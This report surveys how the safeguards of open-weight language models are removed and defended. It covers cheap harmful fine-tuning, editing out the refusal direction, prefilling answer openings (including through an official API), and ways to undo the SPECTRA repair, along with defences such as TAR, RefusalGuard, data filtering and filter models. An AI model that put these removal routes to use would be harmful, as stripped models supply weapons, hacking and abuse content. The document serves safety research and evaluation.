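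A good result also applies only to the weights the builder tested. In 4 of Cao's 40 combinations of model and dataset, some random seeds weakened refusal and others did not, so retraining on the same data can produce an unsafe version even if the last one was safe. A builder who releases a new version every few weeks, as Meta did with its characters, needs to repeat the test each time, with jailbreaks as well as plain requests. The test needs to be run on the compressed copy if the product uses one.

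## Tests in which someone running the model removes its safeguards

Chat users can only add text to a conversation, but people running the model can also retrain it on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, which makes it more likely to comply. They can edit the weights without any training, for instance to suppress the direction in the model's activations that Arditi and colleagues linked to refusal. They can also write the first words of each answer and let the model continue, without changing the weights.

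Retraining a model and editing its weights both produce a new set of weights, so one person can do the work and thousands can download the result. Writing the start of the model's reply for it has to be done with every request, but it takes no training and almost no computing power.

### The falling cost of retraining

Meta invested heavily in the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, including extensive red-teaming. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid that training in all three sizes of the model (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) with one GPU and a budget of less than $200. The largest version then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests and kept its general abilities.

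The price soon fell much further. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports that standard methods removed the safety fine-tuning from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and that newer methods took 30 minutes. The 8-billion-parameter version took one to five minutes. According to the paper, this had needed hundreds of processor-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023. The output can be a file of less than 100 megabytes that other people add to their own copy of Llama, so only one person has to do the training.

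These figures cover rented computing time and leave out the skill needed to set up the training. In 2023 that skill was probably a bigger obstacle than the $200.

### FAR.AI's tests on DeepSeek R1 and closed models

Some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune a model over the internet without giving them the weights. In *Illusory Safety* (February 2025), Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at FAR.AI fine-tuned three such models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro) and compared them with a fine-tuned open model, a 70-billion-weight Llama that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1.

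StrongREJECT scored the answers, giving refusals zero and rating other answers by how specific and convincing they were. Before the fine-tuning, all four models refused almost everything, and the highest harmfulness score was Gemini's 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80% and rarely refused.

The full R1, which has 671 billion weights, was not among the four fine-tuned models. Murphy's group tested it only with jailbreak prompts, where it seemed somewhat less robust than the others. The fine-tuning result therefore applies to the smaller imitation of R1, though nothing in the other tests suggests that the full model would have held up better.

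A damaged model can also score high. One version of the R1 imitation with its safeguards removed scored above 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests, but the researchers read its answers and found that it had stopped reasoning and that the quality had dropped sharply. They instead reported a lower-scoring version whose answers were typically detailed. However, StrongREJECT does not check whether a detailed answer is correct.

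OpenAI and Anthropic screened customers' training data for harmful material, but this did not stop the tests. Google's service did not block such data. According to Murphy's group, a simple filter on the fine-tuned models' answers would have stopped these attacks on the closed models. The developer of a closed model can add that filter at any time, but someone running an open-weight model themselves can leave it out.

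FAR.AI's full paper, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), followed in July. It reports that fine-tuning a closed model cost about $50 on average and took between 1.5 and 4 hours. Fine-tuning the open-weight models took 15 minutes on average, but those models had only 8 billion weights. Removing the safeguards usually left general knowledge intact. Three of four OpenAI models scored about as well as before on a broad exam-style test, while GPT-4.1 mini scored worse. Safeguards were not reliably harder to remove from newer models, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was much more susceptible than Gemini 1.5 Flash.

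### How the gap grows with model size

How much a stripped model could help someone do harm depends on what it knows as well as on how often it complies. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine the two in a measure they call effective dangerous capability:

E = a × c

Here a is the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks, and c is its compliance rate on open-ended harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference that removal makes:

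G = E_stripped − E_released

Suppose a small model answers 45% of the knowledge questions correctly and a large one answers 75%. Both comply with 10% of harmful requests as released and 95% once their safeguards are removed. E, the product of accuracy and compliance, rises by 0.38 for the small model (from 0.045 to 0.43) and by 0.64 for the large one (from 0.075 to 0.71). Both refusal rates fell by the same amount, but removing the large model's safeguards exposed more knowledge.

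Dombrowski's group found this pattern in Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion, and the gap widened with size. Larger models had more knowledge of dangerous biology, and the versions with their safeguards removed complied at high rates. A large model that refuses nearly everything can therefore look as safe as a small one in an ordinary refusal test, even though removing its safeguards would expose much more of this knowledge.

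The researchers both retrained models and edited their weights. Editing took less computing power and did less damage to answers to harmless questions, so a self-hoster may not have to give up usefulness to get a model that complies with harmful requests.

The measure exaggerates the danger of the smallest models. Each knowledge question has four options, so a model that knows nothing would score about 25% by guessing, and if it complied with every harmful request, its E would be 0.25. The measure also uses different questions to test knowledge and compliance, and the harmful requests have no reference answers, so a stripped model might answer the knowledge questions correctly and still give useless instructions. Dombrowski's group knew of no benchmark that paired realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and they note that publishing one could be a security risk.

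### The Financial Times and Alice test

In May 2026, the Financial Times (FT) and the AI safety group Alice showed that removing a model's safeguards now takes little skill. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reprints the FT's article. The FT used free software to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes "without any specialist hardware". The altered model then answered questions the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison.

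The FT and Alice also tested an altered version of Google's Gemma 3. It answered a question about a chemical attack on a crowded place, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. Reports that the test used Gemma 4 confuse it with a claim in the same article by the software's creator, who told the FT that he had removed Gemma 4's safeguards within 90 minutes of its release. The article describes no test of that version.

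The software's creator is also the source of the best-known figures. He said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release the year before, and that these models had been downloaded 13 million times. He has an interest in reporting large numbers, but his count leaves out models whose safeguards people removed by other means.

The FT's test is a much weaker measurement than FAR.AI's. The article gives no compliance rates and doesn't describe the computer or specify which size of Llama 3.3 was used. The well-known version has 70 billion weights and would not fit on most laptops without heavy compression. The test does show that reporters could do what had taken specialists days of work a few years earlier. People who download one of the 3,500 models don't have to remove any safeguards themselves.

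Google replied that the technique is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it tests its open models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses its open models' capabilities before release and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can reduce that risk enough. Both replies focus on what a model can do, which does not change when someone removes its refusals.

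### Supplying the opening of Kimi K3.1 Pro's answers

Retraining a very large model to remove its safeguards is harder because the hardware is expensive. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and its launch post on the Kimi website places the model in the "3T class", meaning roughly 3 trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, the file would take up about 6 terabytes, more than 40 times as much as Llama 3.1 70B. But anyone who can run the model can write the opening words of its answer, which requires no retraining.

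Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, describe tests they ran for FAR.AI in November. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the researchers wrote the opening of its answer themselves, using the same short text every time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The method worked in every threat area they tested.

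Qi and colleagues traced this weakness to refusals that depend on an answer's first few tokens. The rate for Kimi is much higher than in their experiments, but they used the first tokens of ordinary harmful answers as openings, while FAR.AI was looking for one opening that would work on everything.

An attacker can sometimes write the opening of the model's response without hosting the model. Struppek and colleagues did this to DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official API, the paid service that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The attack took them about two and a half hours to develop. A company that rents out a model can block this method by refusing pre-written openings, but nobody can block it on copies that people run themselves.

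### What danger removal adds

A model with little knowledge is not very dangerous even without its safeguards, so a developer deciding whether to publish weights needs to know what the model could do without its refusals. OpenAI tried to measure this before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the role of an attacker who had expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and who could retrain gpt-oss-120b but not build a similar model from scratch.

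OpenAI's researchers first rewarded the company's open-weight model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought its refusal rate to near 0% without hurting its scores on tests such as graduate-level science questions. They then trained it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, which most self-hosters couldn't do. They compared it with OpenAI's closed o3 model and with other companies' open-weight models as released. For the biology comparison, they used a version of o3 with its refusals removed.

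Retraining raised the model's biology scores substantially, partly because it stopped refusing to answer. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained model scored above the estimated level of human experts. The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the two models did about equally well on average.

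The retraining made almost no difference to gpt-oss's hacking performance. The released model had never refused the hacking tasks, so the retraining had no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon. In simulated computer networks, every model, including o3, failed every task when it had no hints.

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI was judging its own product, which it wanted to release, though SecureBio's tests give the biology result some outside support.

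The decision also rested on a comparison with models people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those other models for harm, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss would add to what an attacker could already get. But they also point out that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them appearing to add much.

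The hacking result quickly became outdated. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. These tests differ from OpenAI's, so they can't measure the rate of progress, but they show an open-weight model getting about halfway through an attack, whereas the model in OpenAI's tests failed every task. K3's safeguards also allowed exploit development, so a self-hoster would have had little reason to remove them for that purpose. According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot cut hacking data for the later K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights.

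### Closed models break too, and much of the information is public

One reply from defenders of open release is that people can also break closed models, so withholding the weights adds little safety. FAR.AI's fine-tuning results support this for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and the Gemini models, where each fine-tuning job cost about $50. Later evidence is less favorable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also from FAR.AI, estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that reliably gets help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading closed models. The testers found such jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack they ran, and they found no such jailbreak for either model below an estimated $14,000. The estimated costs for the four models differed more than a hundredfold.

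Some closed models are easy to break, and others are now expensive to break. Removing refusals from the open-weight models in these tests took a few dollars or a few hours' work. A break also lasts longer in an open model, because the developer can't change copies people have already downloaded.

The other reply is that much harmful information is already in libraries and on the web. This applies somewhat to the FT's question about a lethal dose, because toxicology references print that figure. It applies much less to the card-stealing code, which the model wrote on request, and not at all to the stories of child sexual abuse, because the text itself is harmful. Help with a failed experiment is a harder case, because the facts may be public while the diagnosis of what went wrong is not.

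None of these tests shows how much a model without safeguards helps someone who already has a search engine, because none compared people using the model with people using only the web. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other models and with experts, and the safety gap compares a model with and without its safeguards. Murphy's group argues that people should judge every fine-tunable model as if its "evil twin" were already in circulation, but in early 2025 it called the evidence on real harm mixed. The group's rule makes sense for a developer deciding whether to publish weights, since the developer can't take them back, but it is too pessimistic as a description of every product that uses those weights.

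### What these tests mean for a consumer product

Users of a finished chat product normally don't have the access that someone hosting the model has, so the 99.4% figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't show how often they could get harmful answers. This applies even to Moonshot's own Kimi app, which runs the same model. The jailbreak tests are a closer guide for these users.

The product builder's software determines how much of this access reaches the user. Some role-play programs let people edit a character's last message and have the model continue from it. A builder that adds this feature lets chat users control how an answer begins, unless the software checks the edited text.

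A builder can also put a model with its safeguards removed into a product. Such models are free to download, and a builder might choose one deliberately because refusals spoil role-play or annoy customers. It might also choose one unknowingly, by picking a derivative for its writing style and never testing its refusals. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. In each case, the chat user gets a model that rarely refuses, without having to attack it.

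Nobody has published a count of consumer products that run on stripped models, and the figure of 13 million downloads doesn't show whether any of those copies went into one. A builder can check its own model with a few dozen plainly worded harmful requests, because a stripped model will answer most of them. Measuring the partial damage from ordinary fine-tuning takes a larger test.

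## Trials of training methods meant to make safeguards last

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't stop people from retraining it, but before release it can train the model so that later fine-tuning does less damage to its refusals, or keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. A product builder has further options because it controls its own fine-tuning and can repair the model afterwards.

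Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim of these training methods is to make removal burdensome. A useful trial therefore measures how much training an attacker needs to remove the safeguards and how much the protection reduces the model's ordinary abilities.

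### Training against simulated attacks

Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues introduced the best-known method, TAR, in 2024. The developer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples as an attacker would, and measures how often the copy now complies. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, and repeats this with other attacks. Training on ordinary text at the same time is meant to keep the model useful. In simplified form, the training minimises:

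L(θ) = λ₁ · mean over attacks a of L_safe(a(θ)) + λ₂ · L_useful(θ)

Here a(θ) is the set of weights that attack a produces from θ. L_safe is high when a model complies with harmful requests, L_useful is high when it does badly at ordinary tasks, and the developer chooses λ₁ and λ₂. Ordinary safety fine-tuning lowers L_safe at the weights the developer releases, while TAR lowers it at the weights an attacker would end up with. But the developer can simulate only a sample of attacks, and a real attacker may use different data or take larger steps.

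Booster, a later method, looks only one step ahead:

L(θ) = L_safe(θ) + λ [ H(θ) − H(θ − αg) ]

H is the model's loss on harmful answers, which is low when the model gives them readily. The vector g is the gradient of H, scaled to length one, and α is the step size. The bracketed term is how much an attacker would lower H in one step. If H is 3.0 and a harmful training step would lower it to 2.4, the term is 0.6. Booster looks for weights where the same step would lower H less, for example only to 2.9. An attack of several hundred steps can still move the weights far from where Booster measured this drop.

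### The Waterloo and FAR.AI tests

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering. Some trained the model on harmless data, as a product builder would. Others trained it on harmful answers, sometimes in other languages or together with a jailbreak, and one altered the model's activations without changing its weights.

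For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers' software tried 40 settings. It discarded any that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test, by more than 10%. It then kept the remaining setting with the highest StrongREJECT score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The MMLU-Pro limit excludes badly damaged models; without it, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on that test from 59% to 18%.

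Each of the 21 models had a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Five of the models were copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released with extra protection. The table compares two of these copies with the original. CRL trains a model to keep its activations for harmful and harmless text far apart.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Exam accuracy before any attack | Worst harmfulness score after attack |
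|---|---|---|
| No extra protection | about 45% | 0.88 |
| CRL | about 45% | 0.87 |
| TAR | about 18% | 0.76 |

TAR made the worst attack somewhat less effective, but the protected model had lost more than half its exam accuracy before any attack, which would make it unsuitable for a product such as a shopping assistant. About 8 percentage points of that loss came from answers that weren't in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

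Hossain and colleagues also applied seven protections themselves, each to three models. Booster, CRL and two others left the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the unprotected score on the two models for which the comparison is clearest. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' exam accuracy from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet the average harmfulness score still reached at least 0.70.

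These results fit a finding by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain's group, that research on such defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best result to hold up against outside attackers is several hundred steps.

The University of Waterloo announced the findings in August 2026 in *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. The announcement describes the 21 models as among the most popular and says that all of them could be altered "despite their built-in safeguards". That wording is too broad, because some of the 21 are base models with no chat or safety fine-tuning, and none is close in size to the largest open models. Hossain is more careful in the announcement, saying that today's defences "don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee" that a released model stays safe.

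Size alone did not protect models, though. In smaller follow-up tests, fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, both higher than the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families under the same kind of attack. Neither large model had added safeguards, so TAR or Booster might still work better at that size.

These tests follow much of what Casper and colleagues recommend. They want developers to test open-weight models both with prompts and under realistic tampering, including harmless fine-tuning, harmful fine-tuning and other changes to the model. They don't count filters, which a self-hoster can switch off, as safeguards specific to open weights. Hossain's group also requires the tester to search for the attacker's best settings and to check that the altered model still works.

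### Why protection against accidents may not stop an attacker

CRL helped when the fine-tuning data was harmless. The average harmfulness score after such training was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. After fine-tuning on malicious data, the score was 0.85 with or without CRL.

Hossain's group also found that defences worked better against a weaker attack. It limited the training to 64 steps, made only 2% of the data harmful, and tuned the defences' settings against that attack. Booster then cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, and a version of TAR cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 0.39 to 0.22. Booster lowered the score of the base version of Llama-3-8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, every version scored at least 0.82. The weaker attack resembles a case where a builder's customer dialogues contain a few unnoticed bad examples.

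A builder trains a model for a purpose such as better answers about refunds and stops when the answers are good enough, whereas an attacker trains it directly to comply with harmful requests and can discard every run that fails. If a defence survives 95% of training runs, a builder who trains once has a 5% chance of losing the safeguards, while an attacker who makes 40 independent attempts has an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of removing them at least once.

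### RefusalGuard

A builder can go further and protect the refusal mechanism while it fine-tunes. RefusalGuard, the method of Asif and Amiri, starts by measuring the refusal cone in the original model at several layers. It then freezes all the model's weights and trains small add-on modules that edit the activations as text passes through. The builder trains these modules on its own task, with a penalty on any edit that moves the activations along the refusal directions:

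L = L_task + λ Σ ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

Here h is an activation before the edit and h′ is the same activation after it. P keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a toy model with two activations, of which only the first concerns refusal, an edit of (3, 4) would incur a penalty of 9λ. The change of 4 in the second activation adds no penalty, so the model can still learn the task in that direction.

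The main stress test was fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark that counted as successful attacks after this fine-tuning. It also gives accuracy on school mathematics. Circuit Breaker and RepBend are earlier methods that also work on activations.

| Method | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success, Gemma-2-9B | Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics, Gemma-2-9B |
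|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, no protection | 70.5% | 69.0% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| Circuit Breaker | 23.0% | 26.0% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| RepBend | 12.0% | 14.5% | 70.5% | 65.0% |
| RefusalGuard | 0.85% | 1.25% | 67.0% | 60.4% |

The safer methods were also less accurate. RefusalGuard scored 9 to 10 points lower than LoRA in mathematics and about 6 points lower on two other tests. Asif and Amiri call this difference modest, but developers fine-tune to gain such points and may disagree.

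The near-zero attack success rates may also overstate how well RefusalGuard works. Asif and Amiri report a second measure, which appears to be the share of answers that received the top harmfulness rating. It ranges from 21% to 35% for RefusalGuard across the two models and three benchmarks, compared with 66% to 69% for LoRA. If that is what it measures, a judge rated many answers as seriously harmful that the attack success rate counted as safe. RefusalGuard still does much better than LoRA on this measure, but the difference is a factor of two or three, compared with eighty for attack success rates.

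An attack with ten examples is very small, and RefusalGuard protects a model only while the person training it applies the method. Setting λ to zero turns the method into ordinary fine-tuning. RefusalGuard could therefore suit a builder who can't fully check the chat logs used for training, or a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers, but it doesn't restrict people who host the model themselves.

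### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo refusal training. But if the model never learned the dangerous material, an attacker has to teach it, which takes far more text and computing power.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data. They ran a first check that took little compute, then a more careful one on the documents it flagged. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on the dangerous material and about as well on unrelated subjects. They withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on biothreat text, more than ten times as much as the post-training protections tested for comparison.

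According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but also removed many harmless documents. O'Brien is also an author of their review, so it isn't an outside assessment. The 10,000 steps come from the inventors' own tests, and such figures have often shrunk when other people attacked a defence. The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so a product that lets its model search the web restores part of what the filter removed.

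Casper and colleagues report that filtering training data was ineffective in one test on OpenAI's gpt-oss. They conclude that the effect of filtering tends to last when it removes a whole scientific or engineering field, but not when it removes a niche topic. Comparisons are difficult because developers often don't publish how much data they filtered or how much computing power they used to do it. A developer may also not learn that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, and fixing it then means starting again.

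Hacking is harder to remove than biology, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit. Moonshot tried to remove it from Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose as training continued. It traced the rise to security material in the reinforcement learning tasks and in the general data for mid-training, a stage between the main run and fine-tuning. It removed the material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

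Moonshot then measured the effect on an in-house test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin gives the scores for the other models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
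| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without them, the new training would have raised the score 57 points above K3's, and the cuts prevented fewer than 10 points of that gain. Kimi describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so the cuts presumably did not remove what K3 had already learned about security. General coding practice may also teach much of what an exploit requires. The cuts seem to have done little harm to ordinary usefulness, since the released model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents.

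According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot said it didn't want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It may have met that aim. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the model performed about as well as a closed model from June 2026 on three new cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks). Neither model completed the hardest range. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level, so the cuts did not keep advanced hacking ability from the public. Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how much training on security data would restore the missing 9.5 points.

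### Harms that need no special knowledge

The most likely harms from a companion app are different. To tell a lonely user that nobody likes them, a model needs only ordinary words and some understanding of what hurts people. That same understanding lets it comfort someone or write a convincing villain. Casper and colleagues report that filtering training data for toxicity, or for how a model responds to harmful requests, has not produced durable safeguards.

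Sexual conversation with minors is an even clearer example of a harm that filtering training documents cannot prevent. A model that can write a love scene for adults already has the ability, and the same sentences may be acceptable or harmful depending on the user's age. A developer could remove all romantic and sexual writing, but that would make the model worse at legitimate fiction and relationship advice, and a builder or self-hoster could restore the style with a modest amount of fine-tuning. For these harms, a product still depends on the model's refusals and the builder's checks, such as finding out a user's age.

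### Repairing a fine-tuned model without retraining

A builder whose model has already lost refusals can try to put them back. Chhabra and colleagues do this with a direct edit to the weights, which they call SPECTRA. They first measure the refusal direction r in the original chat model. Next they run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and find the few directions in which a layer's output is most active. Then they change the layer's weights W:

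W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

Π keeps only the part of the output that lies in those active directions, and α sets the strength of the edit. If the layer used to produce the output h, it now produces:

h′ = h + β r, with β = α rᵀ Π h

The edit pushes the output toward refusal by an amount β that depends on the input. β should be large for harmful requests, because their outputs should lie largely within the active directions, and near zero for harmless ones. The builder makes the edit once, and the edited model takes no extra compute to run.

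Chhabra's group tested five public derivatives of two older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B. The table gives the success rates of three automated jailbreaks (GCG, GPTFuzz and TAP) before and after the repair. GPTFuzz and TAP need only chat access, unlike GCG.

| Fine-tuned model | GCG | GPTFuzz | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 31% → 6% | 8.8% → 0% | 22% → 0% |
| Llama 2, law | 66% → 43% | 15% → 13% | 58% → 0% |
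| Llama 2, finance | 62% → 47% | 7.8% → 7.8% | 28% → 0% |
| Gemma 2, medical | 36% → 0% | 68.6% → 7% | 36% → 0% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 66% → 1% | 64.7% → 0% | 8% → 10% |

The repair worked very well on Gemma and on the medical version of Llama, but the law and finance versions of Llama remained easy to break with GCG. The repair also made models more resistant to harmful requests from their own field, although it used no safety data from that field. In the Gemma finance model, the success rate of these requests fell from 72% to 7%.

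The method did little harm to the models' usefulness on most measures. The share of 1,000 harmless instructions that the models refused changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points, whereas five competing methods raised it by an average of 7.5 to 94 points. Gemma's finance version, whose safety improved most, lost 5 points on a reading test. In long conversations, the finance version's score for remembering earlier instructions fell from 29% to 13%, while the medical version's rose from 10% to 24%. All the models did poorly on that test to begin with, so a builder of a companion app would need to test memory for instructions on its own model.

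The builder also needs the original chat model and has to find suitable settings for each derivative. The main experiments don't include further fine-tuning after the repair, so a builder who retrains a model should plan to repeat the repair.

The repair gives little protection once an attacker has the weights. Everything it adds lies along r, and Arditi and colleagues showed how to suppress this kind of direction. Since the original chat model is public, an attacker can measure r too and remove the whole repair by suppressing r at the edited layers. Chhabra's group expects that attacks designed specifically against SPECTRA could bypass it.

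### Training a safe role

Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, propose replacing most refusal training with training in a character. Their method is an alternative form of safety fine-tuning, but a builder could also apply it to a model that has already been safety fine-tuned.

The researchers began with about 600 questions from personality tests and a survey of social values, because people with different characters answer such questions differently. A large Qwen model wrote a profile of an honest, kind and capable person, then answered the questions as that person. It also rewrote many of the questions as everyday situations. For example, a question about making friends easily became a story about a gathering in a new neighbourhood. The researchers added 240 harmful prompts, which the character refuses for its own reasons, such as respect for the people who would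 suffer.

The training uses the ordinary supervised loss on these answers and leaves out the profile. The model therefore learns to approximate:

p(y | x; θ) ≈ p(y | x, role)

In other words, the model should answer as the character would without anyone telling it to play one.

Pang's group compared this method with conventional refusal training on a similar amount of data. One test began each answer with a compliant opening. Another used harmless requests that sound dangerous.

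| Model | Harmful answers after a compliant opening: refusal training | Same test: safe role | Harmless requests fully answered: refusal training | Same test: safe role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 42.6% | 16.5% | 30.0% | 54.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, base | 65.1% | 23.3% | 24.4% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 41.3% | 19.6% | 24.0% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, chat version | 6.7% | 1.9% | 56.8% | 66.4% |
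| Qwen2.5-3B, chat version | 17.2% | 28.6% | 26.4% | 42.8% |

On base models, the safe role did better on both counts, and general knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same. But even the role-trained Llama fully answered only 54% of the harmless requests, which would be poor for a consumer product.

The case for the safe role is much weaker for chat models, which product builders usually start from. The chat version of Qwen2.5-3B became more vulnerable to compliant openings than before any extra training, when the rate was 22.5%. On a broader set of harmful requests and jailbreaks, conventional refusal training did slightly better than the safe role on that model and clearly better on Qwen3-4B, with average attack success rates of 0.9% and 3.5%. Pang's group suggests that a chat model already has a settled character, which the new training has to displace.

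That explanation would suggest a problem for companion apps, which give the model another character. The role-trained Llama did resist role-playing jailbreaks better, giving harmful answers to 14% of them, compared with 30% for the conventionally trained one. But in those tests, the competing character was in a user's message. A companion app may put it in the system prompt and fine-tune the model on thousands of lines of that character's dialogue. Pang's main experiments don't test whether the safe role survives that.

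## Experiments on system prompts and filters around the model

A product builder can add protection without changing the model's weights by using the system prompt and filters, and by closing the accounts of people who keep attacking the product. Large cloud platforms offer ready-made filters with lists of banned words and adjustable sensitivity. A builder that runs its model through a hosting company may also get filtering it didn't set up, because the host can enforce its own content policies on incoming requests (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *From Models to Services*).

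### How a filter model learns to judge text

Many filters are fine-tuned open-weight models. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built the first version of Meta's filter from the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. They took opening messages from an existing dataset about harmful requests and had another Llama model write both cooperative answers and refusals. Meta's in-house red team then labelled each message and answer. The researchers trained the filter on three quarters of the resulting 13,997 labelled pairs.

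The filter reads a list of forbidden categories, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required format for its verdict. It returns "safe" or "unsafe", and if the text is unsafe, it adds the codes of the categories that the text violates. The probability of the first word can serve as a score:

s = p("unsafe" | categories, instruction, conversation; φ)

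Here φ denotes the filter's weights. The builder picks a threshold and blocks any text that scores above it. A message with a score of 0.4 gets through at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.3, so a lower threshold blocks more harmful messages but also more harmless ones.

Inan and colleagues wanted the filter to follow any list of categories it was given. In some training examples, they removed the violated categories from the list and changed the label to "safe". A builder can therefore shorten the list without retraining the filter. However, the training data included 3,915 messages about planning crimes and only 89 about suicide and self-harm, a subject that matters a great deal to a companion app. Later filters were trained on far more data. *TRACE* (2026) lists 1.19 million training examples for Qwen3Guard, which is built on Alibaba's Qwen3, and 2.8 million for the newer YuFeng-XGuard.

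OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents an open-weight filter that takes a written policy and the content to check. It returns a verdict on whether the content breaks the policy, along with its reasoning. In an example from UC San Diego's documentation, the policy forbids requests for credentials or secret keys. When a user asks for a key, the filter should report a violation in the category "secrets", and the builder's software then blocks the request.

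The filter is based on an internal OpenAI tool, which was trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded when its verdicts matched those of human experts. A builder can change the filter's policy by editing a paragraph, whereas a conventional classifier has to be retrained on new labelled examples. But the filter's reasoning takes time and computing power. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content for closer review, and even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of its total computing power in some launches.

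### Measured misses and false alarms

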